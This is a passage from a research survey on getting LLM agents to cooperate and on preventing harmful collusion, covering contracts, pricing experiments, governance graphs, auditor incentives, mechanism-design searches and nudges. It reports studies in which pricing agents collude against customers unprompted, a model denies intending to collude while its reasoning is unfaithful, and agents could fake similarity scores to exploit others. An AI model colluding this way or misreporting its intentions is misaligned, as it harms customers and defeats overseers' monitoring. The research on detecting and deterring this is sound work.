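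Both agents reached their goals in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a structured contract and 46% with an ordinary-language contract. Each kind of contract covered roughly 2.6 of the four tiles the agents needed. But agents proposed only 1.4 further deals per game under the ordinary-language contract, compared with 3.0 under the structured one, and often refused to trade because they thought the ordinary-language contract already covered their needs. This supports the legibility explanation, although the experiment used six older or smaller models and mostly ran each board once per model.

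Reputation might also work better if agents had clearer information. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among self-interested agents, donors decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help a recipient, and public messages spread judgements about earlier behaviour. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), such gossip can sustain cooperation when agents read one another's messages before acting. Reputation may therefore have scored low in CoopEval partly because agents had to interpret raw histories.

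Even a clear rule can fail if it is cumbersome. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market in which 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one good and benefited only from consuming the other two. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. From round 51, Ng and Shen added agents that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 agents.

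| Rule | Total utility per honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| No formal rule | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 |

The market worked fairly well without a formal rule because agents traded repeatedly with the same neighbours and remembered who had cheated. Contracts reduced the number of trades from 12,563 to 2,717. In CoopEval one contract covered the whole game, but in this market agents had to propose, review and sign a new one for each deal. They broke 21% of the contracts that came due. Mediation took a single action and guaranteed delivery if both sides used it.

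Ng and Shen ran each rule only once, so the 7% gap between contracts and no formal rule could be due to chance, but the fall in trade is much too large for that. They also tried six prompts for agents trying to undermine mediation. With the most damaging prompt, these agents wrote messages that cited real trades and added accusations about motives that nobody could check. This reduced honest agents' utility by 13%, but the market did not collapse.

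### Cooperation between similar agents

Copies of one model may have another reason to cooperate, because they are likely to make the same choice. Suppose two agents plan to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and one considers defecting. If the other would make the same switch with probability b, defecting earns an expected 1 × b + 3 × (1 − b) = 3 − 2b points. This is less than the 2 points from cooperating when b is above one half. If both plan to defect instead, switching to cooperation earns an expected 2b points, which is more than the 1 point from defecting under the same condition.

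The argument is controversial because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Causal decision theory considers only the effects of a choice, so it still recommends defection. Evidential decision theory also treats the choice as evidence about the other agent, so it can recommend cooperation.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to their partners, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, then went back to defecting at 100%.

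The models paid little attention to where the similarity score came from. Some cooperated even when the prompt said it was based on coin tosses or dice. An agent that can fake its score could therefore persuade others to cooperate and then defect. When Kundu and colleagues calculated real scores from answers to moral or personality questions, the models achieved a little over 70% of the possible gain from cooperation. With scores from a difficult knowledge test, they achieved less than 2% because their answers differed too much. Agents that really are similar could also cooperate against their customers.

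### When is it enough to ask or train agents to cooperate?

Instructions can work well when one organisation controls every agent and tells them all to maximise the group's total, as Huang and colleagues did in the experiments described earlier. In an open market, an agent with such instructions may meet others that exploit it. GPT-4o often cooperated in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and so averaged 0.72 points, when always defecting would have guaranteed it 1.

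Cooperation can also be fragile. Huynh and colleagues ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in English and Vietnamese and multiplied every payoff by 0.1 or 10, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged. Cooperation varied with both payoff size and language. Operators therefore need to test cooperative instructions under the conditions in which their agents will work.

Whether training makes cooperation harder to exploit depends on the method. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards each agent for its own results, turned initially cooperative models into opportunists that could exploit even advanced models. They then trained agents with Advantage Alignment, which accounts for how other agents learn. Across three two-player dilemmas, these agents achieved higher joint payoffs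 and resisted exploitation by greedy partners.

A marketplace operator cannot require visiting agents to be trained this way, but it can offer them mediation or enforceable contracts, which give even a selfish agent a reason to cooperate.

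## Can monitoring and penalties stop AI agents from colluding?

The same conditions that help agents escape a social dilemma can also help them collude, which means cooperating in a way that harms others, as when sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense. A Cournot market with two firms illustrates when collusion is profitable. Each firm chooses how many units to make, each unit costs 10 to make, and the price per unit is 100 − Q, where Q is the firms' total output.

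A firm earns the most by making 45 − q/2 units when its rival makes q. If both firms do this, each makes 30 units. Both would earn more if each made 22.5, but then either firm could gain by making more.

| | Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (equilibrium) | 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| Collusion | 22.5 | 22.5 | 55 | 1012.5 | 1012.5 |
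| Firm 1 cheats | 33.75 | 22.5 | 43.75 | 1139.1 | 759.4 |

As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of punishment can sustain collusion without any agreement. Suppose two agents each make 22.5 units per round until one cheats, after which both make 30 forever. Cheating raises the cheater's profit by 126.6 in that round but lowers it by 112.5 in every later round, so collusion is an equilibrium when the chance of another round is at least 0.53.

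### Collusion without an agreement

Older pricing algorithms could learn to collude by trial and error, but only after long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language models do it without such training. In late 2023 and early 2024, they had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and was told to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not exchange messages, and their prompts did not suggest colluding. Prices still settled above the competitive level of 1.47, and in some runs above the 1.92 that a monopolist owning both firms would charge.

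Concern about price wars was one reason the agents set high prices. Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran the next period. The agent then set a higher price. Agents also tended to cut their prices after a rival did, which is consistent with punishing the rival. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79.

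Collusion is less stable when there are many sellers or the sellers differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and instructed most of them to value future profits highly ("patient" agents).

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
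| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A difference in model size did not prevent collusion. When a model with 32 billion parameters competed against one with 14 billion, the larger one led, the smaller one followed, and prices stayed 21% above the competitive level.

### How large must a penalty be?

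In the Cournot market, collusion earns each firm an extra 112.5 per round. If a regulator detects it with probability p and imposes a penalty S, the expected gain disappears when pS is at least 112.5. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 450 for each round of collusion.

A smaller penalty can be enough when threats sustain collusion, because the penalty makes continuing to collude less valuable. If the chance of another round is 0.8 and the regulator fines the firms only while both restrict output, any penalty above about 259 makes cheating more profitable than colluding.

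The form of the penalty also affects the price that colluding firms charge. A fixed fine does not depend on the price, so firms that collude despite it will still charge 55. Damages grow with the overcharge, so they give colluding firms a reason to charge less. Suppose that, one time in four, each firm must pay back everything it charged above 40 on each unit sold. The most profitable price for the two firms together is then 50. If they must pay back double, it falls to 40, the competitive price.

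*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested such damages in Fish and colleagues' market, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and a prompt that had produced high prices. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the agents' prices averaged 0.57 with no intervention. A warning that the market was monitored lowered the average to 0.24, and deducting expected damages from profits lowered it to 0.08. Garra did not tell the agents how the damages worked, so they could respond only to their reduced profits. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study used only one model and seven runs per condition.

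### What should a monitor check?

Monitors cannot rely on an agent's own account of its behaviour, or on its reasoning alone, to detect collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant to collude, it answered that it would not. *Faithful yet Collusive*, a study covered in the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), found that the most collusive model stated its intention to cooperate, but its reasoning was unfaithful. The model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

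Inspecting the model and its prompt is also not enough. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market for identical products, where most standard pricing algorithms end up setting prices near cost. Language-model agents that set a price every period after seeing their rival's past prices could keep prices high. Agents that revised their pricing plan only every 25 periods, using a summary of past results, moved towards the competitive price.

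*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) instead tests for enforcement, meaning the punishment of rivals that deviate from the cartel. This comes closer to distinguishing collusion from prices that are high for some other reason.

### How a governance graph works

*Institutional AI*, the proposal to align whole systems of agents, places the rules outside the agents, on the grounds that a capable agent may treat instructions as non-binding. The rules form a governance graph, a public map of the statuses an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. A companion paper from January 2026, also called *Institutional AI*, built such a graph for a Cournot market. A firm in this market can be active, warned, fined, suspended or credited (a short period of rehabilitation). A public file called the manifest sets out the graph, the penalties and the ways to recover.

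Two programs apply the manifest. The Oracle looks for evidence and the Controller carries out sanctions. A case passes through them as follows:

1. The Oracle compares the firms' quantities and market shares with fixed thresholds. It looks for firms that change output in step, output that stays too similar between firms, high market concentration, and firms that specialise in one product.
2. If the figures cross a threshold, the Oracle opens a case. It is ordinary software and does not use a language model.
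3. The policy in the manifest selects a move, such as from active to warned.
4. The Controller checks that the graph allows the move and that any waiting period has ended. It then changes the firm's standing, deducts any fine and adds an entry to a permanent log.
5. Before the next round, each firm receives a notice that gives both firms' standings, its own penalties and the way to recover.

Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%. In the simple market above, the lowest fine for a colluding firm would be 354, too little to deter collusion if the chance of detection is one in four. The next level, 759, would be enough. Persistent coordination can lead to suspension, during which the firm produces nothing. A firm that behaves well for two consecutive rounds can earn a credit and use it to lower its fine by one level.

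### The Institutional AI experiment

The experiment used a market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which agents had divided the products between them. Two firms each made two products. One firm paid 40 per unit to make the first product and 50 to make the second, and its rival's costs were the reverse. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against the other two models.

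Each of these six pairings played 15 runs under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition. The first condition had no governance. In the second, the prompt contained a written "constitution" that prohibited collusion and warned of possible monitoring. The third used the governance graph. A score from 0 to 4 measured how much the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market was, compared with the competitive equilibrium.

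| | No governance | Constitution only | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |

The graph lowered the average score in all six pairings. The constitution had no consistent effect. It lowered Grok-4 Fast's average from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60.

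It is less clear that the fines caused the improvement, because firms under the graph also received a notice every round, which advised them to diversify across products whenever they were under sanction. Testing the same notices without fines would separate the two effects. The graph also did not fully deter the agents, since 81 of the 90 runs led to at least one sanction and the Controller imposed 427 fines in total.

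A larger problem is that the score measures how firms divide the products, not what customers pay. In the competitive equilibrium, a firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and both products sell for 63.3. In the 2024 study, firms often settled on roughly 80 and 5. This division gets a score indicating severe collusion, yet the price would be only 57.5. If both firms instead cut output of both products by a fifth from the equilibrium level, the price would rise to 70.7 and their profits by 10%, but the score would be 0.

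The profit figures do not show whether customers benefited. Average total profit per run fell from 79,829 without governance to 66,815 under the graph, but fines may account for some of the fall. The paper's "profit excess" measure compares the profit from a whole run with the competitive profit from a single round, about 2,889 for the two firms together. The ungoverned firms earned about 27.6 times that amount, so if a run lasted 28 rounds or more, they earned less than they would have by competing. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that the graph reduced specialisation, but little evidence that it lowered prices.

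### Is it enough to tell agents not to collude?

Telling agents not to collude had opposite effects in two other experiments. Keppo and colleagues found that this instruction lowered the prices set by two patient GPT-5-mini agents from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. The same model scored worse under the constitution in the Institutional AI experiment, although the two experiments measured different things. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), an instruction to avoid collusion raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90, close to the monopoly price of 1.925. The agents' profits fell at the same time, so their prices were both high and poorly chosen.

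A prompt is therefore an unreliable safeguard even when a firm wants to obey the law. A firm that doesn't want to can delete the instruction, and Keppo and colleagues note that a regulator may be unable to verify what a prompt contains.

### When the inspector has incentives too

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economics of law enforcement to alignment. It starts from Gary Becker's 1968 argument that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. It then adds an auditor that also needs an incentive to do its work. Catching misbehaviour increases the auditor's payoff, while each inspection or false accusation reduces it.

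Suppose an agent gains 112.5 by colluding. The auditor loses 20 whenever it inspects, gains 200 if it catches the agent colluding, and loses a further 100 if the agent is honest. In equilibrium, the auditor inspects just often enough to make the agent indifferent between colluding and competing, and the agent colludes just often enough to make the auditor indifferent about inspecting.

| Penalty for the agent | Auditor's loss from a false accusation | Chance of inspection | Chance that the agent is honest |
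|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 100 | 25% | 60% |
| 900 | 100 | 12.5% | 60% |
| 450 | 0 | 25% | 90% |

Doubling the penalty halves the number of inspections but doesn't change how much agents collude. When agents collude less, an auditor finds less and inspects less, until colluding is worthwhile again. Changing the auditor's rewards is more effective than raising the penalty. A regulator can also prevent this cycle by committing to a fixed rate of inspection. The Oracle, for example, checks every round, even if it rarely finds anything.

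Agarwal and colleagues add that real agents may never settle into this equilibrium, so they adjust the rewards during training. They trained two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One copy wrote a program or declined to answer, and the other could write a test to expose a bug. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards based on recent results. The share of responses that were incorrect programs fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed near 60% under fixed rewards. On a separate benchmark, the share was 57%, compared with 84% for a model trained with a fixed reward for correctness. But the model trained with adjusted rewards declined more often and solved fewer problems. They did only one training run for each method.

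### Costs, mistakes and unresponsive agents

Monitoring is worthwhile only if it costs less than the harm it prevents. In the simple Cournot market, collusion costs customers 787.5 per round and earns the two firms 225, a net loss of 562.5. If inspecting one round in four is enough to stop it, each inspection can cost up to 2,250 before monitoring costs more than the loss it prevents.

False accusations weaken deterrence because they also punish firms that compete. If a regulator detects collusion with probability p and wrongly fines a competing firm with probability f, the penalty S must satisfy (p − f)S ≥ 112.5. With detection at 25% and false accusations at 10%, the minimum penalty rises from 450 to 750, and an honest firm expects to lose 75 per round. The governance graph could also lead to fines for firms that aren't colluding, since a firm may specialise because it makes one product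 more cheaply. Firms that made 80 and 5 units could each face a first fine of about 503, even though their customers would pay less than in the competitive equilibrium.

Penalties also work only if the agent or its owner responds to them. Garra's agents had instructions to maximise profit and saw their profits fall. An agent that keeps no record of past fines, or whose instructions mention only sales, has no reason to change, so the penalty works only if its owner steps in. Agarwal and colleagues' penalties change the model directly through training, which a market regulator usually can't do. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) considers adapting other human tools, including leniency for those who report collusion. Leniency raises the chance of detection without more inspections, but an agent will report only if it or its owner values the reduced penalty.

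Changing the market itself does not require catching colluders. Garra obtained the largest effect by adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level. The index fell to −0.37, meaning that prices were below even the new competitive level. Regulators can rarely create a competitor, but they can limit what existing competitors know about each other. The US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage did this by restricting the use of competitors' non-public data in pricing software. Keppo and colleagues' results for agents with unequal data support that approach.

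## Can good rules be found by simulation or learning?

A few lines of algebra gave the fee that steers the four pool agents to 46 tokens. Few real settings are that simple, and nobody has a formula for the best fines in a governance graph or the best taxes in an economy where agents trade and learn. Automated mechanism design replaces the algebra with a search. A computer varies the rules, simulates how agents respond to each version, and keeps the version that scores best on a stated goal. According to *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm first formalised the problem in 2002.

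In the pool game, the search could try different fees and record what the simulated agents do.

| Fee per token | Total taken | Group earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6 | 33.9 |
| 0.4 | 60.8 | 47.4 |
| 0.8 | 48.0 | 52.8 |
| 0.9 | 44.8 | 52.9 |
| 1.2 | 35.2 | 50.0 |

A finer search between 0.8 and 0.9 would find the fee of about 0.86 without any theory. But how well that fee works in practice depends on how closely the simulated agents behave like the real ones.

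### Why the search is difficult

Finding good rules is a two-level problem. The designer chooses rules r, and the agents then adapt until they settle into some behaviour x*(r). The designer wants the r that maximises W(r, x*(r)), where W measures how well the goal is met. Each set of rules therefore needs its own simulation, and the agents must finish adapting before the designer judges the result.

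A designer who judges a rule before agents finish adapting may choose a bad one. Suppose the designer measures the group's total earnings when the pool agents have moved only halfway from 18.4 tokens each to their new equilibrium. A fee of 1.725 then looks perfect, because each agent is taking the ideal 11.5 tokens. When they finish adapting, each takes 4.6 and the group earns 33.9, the same as with no fee.

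If the designer and the agents learn at the same time, every change in the rules makes some of what the agents have learned outdated. The search can also stop at a mediocre answer. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that its algorithm reaches a stationary point, where no small change to the incentives helps but a large one might. The paper also assumes that agents with several equally good responses pick the one the designer prefers.

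Some designers avoid the second level by considering only rules under which honesty is an agent's best choice, so the agents have nothing to learn. Researchers have used neural networks to find auctions with this property. However, *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that automated mechanism design mostly assumes known payoffs, a finite list of actions and a fairly stable setting, while many rules for AI agents are written in ordinary language for open-ended tasks.

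### Learned taxes and learned redistribution

Taxation is a useful test because economists already have a benchmark, a formula that Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001. For a flat tax, it gives a best rate of (1 − G)/(1 − G + e). The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which incomes rise when the share people keep after tax rises by 1%. G is the value of leaving an extra coin with taxpayers in proportion to their incomes, divided by the value of sharing it equally. If G is 0.5, the best rate is 50% when e is 0.5 and 33% when e is 1.

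*The AI Economist* trained both the taxpayers and the government with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn rewards. Either four or ten agents gathered wood and stone, traded and built houses over ten tax years. A planner, acting as the government, set the tax rate for each income bracket and returned the revenue to the agents in equal shares. The 2021 version, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues, kept the learning stable by exposing the agents to random taxes before the planner began to optimise the rates.

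In a one-step economy that met Saez's assumptions, the planner found nearly the same taxes as his formula. In the four-agent trading economy, the planner's taxes scored 12% higher than the formula's on equality multiplied by productivity. Saez's analysis assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect another's income, but here a heavily taxed builder bought less wood and stone from the others. A standard estimate of the elasticity from the simulated data was 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. With G at 0.5, using 3 instead of 0.87 would cut a flat tax from 36% to 14%.

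In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried to design a mechanism that people would vote for. Groups of four decided how much money to put into a fund that grew by 60%, and the mechanism divided the proceeds. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate earlier players, then trained the mechanism to win the imitators' votes. Among new players, it won 66.2% of the vote against equal shares, 60.8% against payouts proportional to contributions, and 54.5% against a rule that rewarded players for the fraction of their own money they contributed.

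### The LLM Economist

The LLM Economist, a system from July 2025, uses language models for the workers and the tax planner. Each worker has a persona built from US census statistics on income and demographics. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success, and another a 45-year-old teacher who considers taxes a civic duty. A worker with a fixed skill level chooses how much to work and earns its skill times its labour before tax. The main experiments had up to 100 workers and used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

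The planner and the workers act on different timescales:

1. The planner reads the record of earlier taxes and their results, and proposes a rate for each bracket.
2. The workers adjust their labour over a tax year of 128 steps. Their utility stops changing noticeably within about 120.
3. The program collects the taxes and returns an equal share to every worker.
4. The planner sees the resulting social welfare and revises the rates.

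The models' parameters stay the same throughout. All learning happens through the text that each model reads, which the project calls in-context reinforcement learning.

Social welfare is a weighted average of the workers' utilities, which can count some workers' gains more than others'. In one version, utility rises with income and falls with labour according to a standard formula. In the other, called bounded utility, it also depends on the worker's persona. For example, entrepreneurs become sensitive to taxes when they work more than about 50 hours a week.

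With bounded workers and the seven US federal brackets, the planner's taxes raised welfare by 93% over the actual US rates. A numerical search that started near the planner's answer raised it by 114%. With standard workers and three brackets, Saez's formula also produced higher welfare than the planner, which chose lower rates throughout. The planner did worse in both comparisons, although the project's abstract reports higher welfare than Saez solutions. These results suggest using a language model to find a promising starting point and a numerical method to improve it.

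The ranking of the taxes is more informative than the size of the 93% gain. Adding the same constant to every worker's utility would change the percentage without changing any choices. If welfare rose from 100 to 193, for instance, adding 100 to both figures would reduce the gain from 93% to 46.5%. The 93% therefore does not mean that workers were nearly twice as well off.

### Can a language model write the rules?

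Language models can also search for written rules rather than numerical ones. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) placed six agents in two teams on a small grid, where they gathered materials for building projects. Every ten turns, the program eliminated the agent that had contributed least. A language model revised the rules over 30 rounds, keeping the versions that scored well on a mix of productivity, survival and lack of conflict.

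| Rules | Score | Productivity | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be helpful, harmless and honest" | 0.249 | 30% | 0% |
| Written in one attempt by Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.332 | 51% | 9% |
| Found by the search | 0.556 | 91% | 0% |

The best rules gave agents specific instructions, such as to deposit materials immediately. They also cut conversation from 62.2% of actions to 0.9%.

In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025), a language model could add a statement to one or both players' instructions and change how many rounds of messages they exchanged, but it could not change the payoffs. One of the games was Chicken, in which each player chooses to swerve or stay, and the worst result comes when both stay. The game has two equilibria in which exactly one player swerves, and each player wants the other to swerve.

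Exchanging messages did not reliably get the players to one of these equilibria. They reached one consistently only after Huh and Mohapatra fine-tuned both the players and the designer, and still failed with an untrained designer. A statement can solve Chicken without changing payoffs because once both players expect A to swerve and B to stay, neither gains by doing something else. If a statement asks both players to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player still gains by defecting.

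### Economy of Minds

The systems above use search to change the rules, but in *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) wrote market rules by hand and let the market change the agents. Each agent is a pair of prompts for a shared language model, one for when to offer to act and the other for what to do. It also has a fixed bid and a stock of virtual money.

At every step, the highest bidder among the willing agents acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent to act receives the reward for the task. Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 5 and a verifier bids 7, and the reward for solving the task is 10.

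| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain if solved | Gain if not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Executor | 5 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Verifier | 7 | 10 or 0 | 3 | −7 |

At first, a failure hurts only the verifier. If failures continue, the verifier goes bankrupt, and the executor loses the buyer that made its work profitable. Agents also pay rent, so idle ones eventually disappear. The system creates new agents by varying the prompts of rich agents and correcting those of failed ones. The first time a new agent is willing to act, it bids slightly more than its competitors, which guarantees it one trial.

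Qi and colleagues tested the system on mathematics, financial research, scientific research, chip design and the cost of moving data between cloud servers. On the mathematics problems, the agents started at 15.9% accuracy and reached 57.0% in the best run, compared with 51.9% for a single unrestricted agent using the same model. But the average across runs was 43.9%, so a user who ran the system once would usually have done better with the single agent.

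Other results were stronger. In financial research, the average was 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent. In scientific research, it was 8.5%, compared with 1.8% for a rival method in which agents improve by sharing experience. The cloud program's average cost was 673, compared with 930 for a program evolved by a single coding agent. In chip design, a combined measure of energy and delay was 39.3, compared with 43.1 for a single agent.

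The auction contributed less to the gains than varying successful agents and correcting failed ones. In financial research, the average fell from 52.5% to 48.0% without the auction, to 33.5% without the variation, and to 26.0% without the correction. The experiment is thus better evidence for selection among agents than for auctions. Computing cost also matters, and *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the team plans to compare the system with stronger single models on equal budgets.

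Bankruptcy does not necessarily remove agents that collude. Qi and colleagues note that payments within a group cancel out, so a cartel can survive, and even become a monopoly, if it does not lose money overall to the rest of the system.

### From the simulator to real agents

Real agents may differ from the simulated ones. Koster and colleagues tested whether this matters by training a second mechanism on players that maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. When real people tried both, 57.2% preferred the mechanism trained on imitators. The other mechanism favoured the three poorer players so heavily that the richest player stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share. When all players started with the same amount, the two mechanisms did about equally well.

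The AI Economist's advantage also shrank with real people. In the 2020 study's simulations, the learned taxes improved the balance between equality and productivity by 16% compared with Saez's taxes. With paid human participants, the balance was similar under both, although the learned taxes did better on a welfare measure that gave more weight to people with low incomes.

Rules can fail even when the agents stay the same. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) searched for written rules in a public goods game where the group's contributions were multiplied by 1.5. It then lowered the multiplier without changing the rules, and compared the results with those of agents that voted on their own rules during play.

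| Multiplier | Score with no added rules | Agents' own rules | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The search had produced the rules "contribute 10 tokens each round" and "punish non-contributors". At a multiplier of 0.75, if six agents each contribute 10 tokens, each gets back 7.5. The agents that wrote their own rules could see the new multiplier, but they never proposed punishment in 30 runs across three games. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with rules from a search and letting agents amend them. Another remedy would be to rerun the search whenever the multiplier changes, but the designer would have to notice the change.

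A search may also find rules that work only because the simulator leaves something out. Zheng and colleagues' simulator was detailed enough to reveal one loophole, in which high earners shifted income between tax years. This can lower their tax because the planner often taxed middle incomes at higher rates than high ones. Suppose the rate is 50% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10% on the rest. An agent that earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 118 in total, but one that earns 300 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 78. A simulator that covered only one year could not have revealed this loophole. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the AI Economist's results depend on agents having no responses outside the simulated actions, but real taxpayers can hide income or move away.

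Someone also has to choose the goal, and who should have that authority is a political question that better simulation cannot settle. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, Saez's taxes always beat a version of the US federal schedule on a measure that favoured the poor, but often lost to it on equality multiplied by productivity. *Economic World Model* (2026) used GDP as the goal. On a tax task, a language model that could simulate its proposals before choosing scored about 6% higher than one that could not, but the simulated people also worked longer. GDP includes what they produced in the extra hours but not the leisure they lost.

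### Which checks would make a result trustworthy?

A designer can first test the search on a problem with a known answer, as Zheng and colleagues did with the one-step economy. The designer should then hold the rules fixed and try them on agents that played no part in the search, including models from other developers, while varying the payoffs and group sizes. The average and worst runs matter more than the best one, because a real society of agents may do worse than the best run.

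Some of the new agents should try to defeat the rules. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) does this by evolving the rules of two opposing groups in turn, each against the other's latest version. Readable rules make it easier to spot loopholes before anyone exploits them. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) searches over hospital policies written as short, readable programs and tests them on simulated providers that respond in their own interest, with limits to protect safety and access to care.

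Results should also hold under different welfare measures. Kumar and colleagues gave productivity a weight of 0.5 and conflict a weight of 0.2. Swapping the two weights puts the "helpful, harmless and honest" rules narrowly ahead of those Claude wrote. The rules from the search stay first under any positive weights, because they had the highest productivity, no conflict and the same survival rate as the other two sets.

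The last check is a small trial with real agents. The pool simulator predicts that a fee of 0.4 will lower the total taken from 73.6 to 60.8 tokens. If real agents still take 70, the designer learns that the simulator is wrong before using it to set the full fee.

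## Do nudges work on AI agents?

A fee gives every agent that cares about its payoff a reason to act differently. A nudge doesn't change the payoffs, so whether it works depends on how the agent makes decisions. Experiments since 2024 have found that most language models respond to nudges, often more strongly than people do.

### How well do nudges work on people?

People have limited time and attention, so they take shortcuts. They often keep a default because it takes no effort and they tend to prefer things as they are. A suggestion draws their attention to an option they might have missed, and highlighting leads them to look at some information first. Framing, or how the same facts are described, also affects their choices. Frey and Ethayarajh cite a 1982 finding that patients are far more likely to agree to a treatment when told its survival rate than when told its death rate.

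Social proof is information about what other people chose or liked, such as a "best seller" label. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh et al.) gives two reasons why it works: people want the approval of others, and they treat other people's choices as evidence of quality. The second reason would apply even to a shopper with unlimited attention.

The best-known successful nudge is automatic pension enrolment. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a large US company that began to enrol new employees in its savings plan unless they opted out. Participation among new employees rose from under half to 86%, although the plan's terms stayed the same. Most of the new participants also kept the contribution rate and fund the company had picked, so the default probably lowered saving for some who would otherwise have chosen a higher rate.

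Researchers disagree about how well nudges work on people on average. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If half of a group would choose an option anyway, an effect of that size raises the share to about 67%. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates the average. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for this bias and got 0.04, which would raise the share only to about 52%. They added that some nudges may still work well, because the results varied widely between studies.

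Government trials are less affected by this bias, because researchers can count all of them, published or not. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) examined 126 trials by two "nudge units", teams that design nudges for US government agencies. The average nudge changed the behaviour of 1.4% of the people who received it, compared with 8.7% in academic studies. Most of these trials changed the wording or design of messages, and hardly any changed a default, so the small average does not contradict the pension result.

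### A game with hidden prizes

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, had 14 language models play a game that other researchers had designed to measure how nudges affect people. The player chooses one of several baskets, each holding up to ten of each kind of prize. The player knows what each kind is worth but not how many a basket holds. If prize A is worth 19 points and prize B is worth 11, a basket with eight As and three Bs is worth 185. Before choosing a basket, the player can uncover the numbers one at a time, usually for 2 points each. Picking at random earns 150 points on average, and the best strategy earns about 184.

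| Nudge | What the player sees | People who follow it | Models that follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | An offer, at the start, of the basket with the most prizes | 88% | 100% for GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini |
| Early suggestion | A random basket, recommended before the player chooses | 35% | Significantly more than people for at least eight models |
| Late suggestion | An extra basket, recommended after a first choice | 25% | 42–77% for many models, 7% for o3 Mini |
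| Misleading highlight | Numbers for a less valuable prize cost 1 point to uncover, the others 3 | 57% look there first | 83–100% for eight models |

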